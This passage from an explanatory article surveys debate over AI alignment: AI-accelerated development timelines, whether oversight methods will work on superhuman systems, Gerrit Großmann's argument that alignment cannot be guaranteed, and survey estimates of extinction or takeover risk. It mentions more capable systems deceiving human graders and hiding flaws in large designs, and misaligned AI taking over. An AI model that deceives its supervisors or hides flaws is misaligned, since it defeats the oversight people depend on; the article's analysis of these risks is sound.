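### Faster progress and smarter systems

The iteration argument depends on having enough time between models. If researchers take four months to find and repair a new kind of failure, they can finish before the next model appears when models arrive every six months, but not when they arrive every three.

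Specialists are divided over new evidence on how much AI models speed up AI development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in November 2026 that AI development at Anthropic was already roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic withheld the most important data as confidential. Later that month, OpenAI published fuller data and found only a small speedup on a similar measure. Mother Jones reported both results and the alarm that followed METR's report.

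In July, after the staff letter, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, became more optimistic that society would choose a careful path. In November he wrote that he was "scared, sad, and angry" because he now expected an intelligence explosion in 2027. The two changes are compatible, because the first concerned people's willingness to coordinate and the second how long they have to do it. Ajeya Cotra of METR and Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's board, also voiced alarm in the autumn. Cotra and Christiano are married, and all three belong to a small circle, so their warnings aren't independent evidence.

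Even if developers have enough time, methods that work now may fail on systems more capable than their supervisors. Leike, Hubinger and Greenblatt all consider this the central unsolved problem. A human grader can tell whether a model's short summary is accurate but may be unable to tell whether a thousand-page design has a hidden flaw. Amodei adds that once a system becomes more powerful than humans, the range of things it could do, including deceiving them, expands radically. Leike is therefore cautious about whether step-by-step improvement will extend to superhuman systems, though he is optimistic about the method itself.

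Russell thinks that safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation, because they would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to reach the level of risk people accept from nuclear reactors. Greenblatt believes the existential risk from misalignment depends strongly on how hard people try to reduce it, and could fall to 7% with political will and heavy investment. He therefore has good reason to rate the value of alignment work highly, and he is fairly hopeful about what it could achieve.

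### The argument that alignment can't be solved

Gerrit Großmann, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, argues in a November 2026 paper that alignment lacks a clear target, that nobody can guarantee it in general, and that achieving it might not prevent the worst harms.

People's values differ, conflict and change, so "aligned with human values" doesn't specify a single goal. AI may also change the values by which people later judge it, for example by getting them used to machines that act on their own. Other philosophers have proposed aligning AI with principles that emerge from a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than a single correct set of values, but thinks it only moves the difficulty to deciding which process is fair.

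He argues that even with a fixed target, nobody can certify that a system will meet it wherever people use it. He cites mathematical results showing that for sufficiently general kinds of program, no procedure can always decide whether an alignment property holds for every possible input. Testing can't guarantee this either, because no finite set of tests can cover an infinite range of inputs. Rare failures also add up, since a model that behaves as intended in 999,999 of every million requests would still misbehave a thousand times a day if it received a billion requests daily.

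Systems that each behave well can still cause harm as a group. If a thousand trading programs all followed their owners' instructions to sell as soon as prices fell, together they could cause a crash that no owner wanted, yet someone checking any single program would find nothing wrong.

Großmann mainly argues against the idea that someone could solve alignment once and for all, after which development could safely resume. He accepts that engineers can solve narrow alignment problems under restricted conditions, and that alignment remains an important way to control risk. The impossibility results describe the worst case, so they don't rule out checking some useful systems.

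The optimists don't promise that either. Engineers can't prove that an airliner will survive every storm, but decades of finding and fixing faults have made flying very safe, and Leike hopes for something similar in AI. He and Großmann both think the work has to continue and disagree mainly about how much it can achieve, a question that mathematics about the worst case can't settle. Großmann's third argument is harder for the optimists to answer, because improving each model separately won't necessarily prevent failures of the group as a whole.

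### What safety leaders expect and would pay for

The estimates that specialists quote can't simply be ranked, because they refer to different events.

| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Irving | About 50% | Human extinction |
| Amodei | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
| Safety leaders (median) | 25% | Extinction or permanent loss of human power before 2100, from any cause |
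| Hubinger | Above 10% | AI killing all humans within a decade |
| Dalrymple | 5–8% | Extinction caused by AI |

The safety leaders are 59 people who attended the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting about threats to humanity's future, and let the organizers publish their answers. They answered in February 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in. Their estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine gave 70% or more.

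The median of 25% can't be read as the chance that alignment fails. The question didn't mention AI, and one respondent said most of their probability came from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilization. Others pointed out that humanity might lose power permanently without anything terrible happening to it. The organizers had invited people because they worked on such threats, and critics complained that the list underrepresented academic machine learning and advocates of a pause.

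These leaders were more in favor of putting additional resources into the danger of people using AI to seize power than into the danger of misaligned AI taking over. When asked whether their community should put more resources into each, they averaged +0.78 for the first and −0.14 for the second, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). Technical safety research ranked tenth of 14 fields, behind advocacy and policy, with 15% placing it among those most in need of significantly more money and people.

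Their answers are about where the next dollar should go, and many of them presumably thought alignment already received a large share of the community's resources. Some respondents apparently voted for more of everything, while others assumed a fixed budget in which one cause could gain only if another lost. The organizers had also recommended essays arguing for more attention to human takeovers, which may have influenced some answers. But as in the ESPAI, people who consider a problem very important, in this case some of the people most worried about it, don't necessarily want more work on it than on competing problems.

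Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned toward more resources for countering misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially toward fewer. Gates's interviewees had also disagreed in 2022 about when advanced AI would arrive, but their disagreement was over whether it was decades or centuries away.
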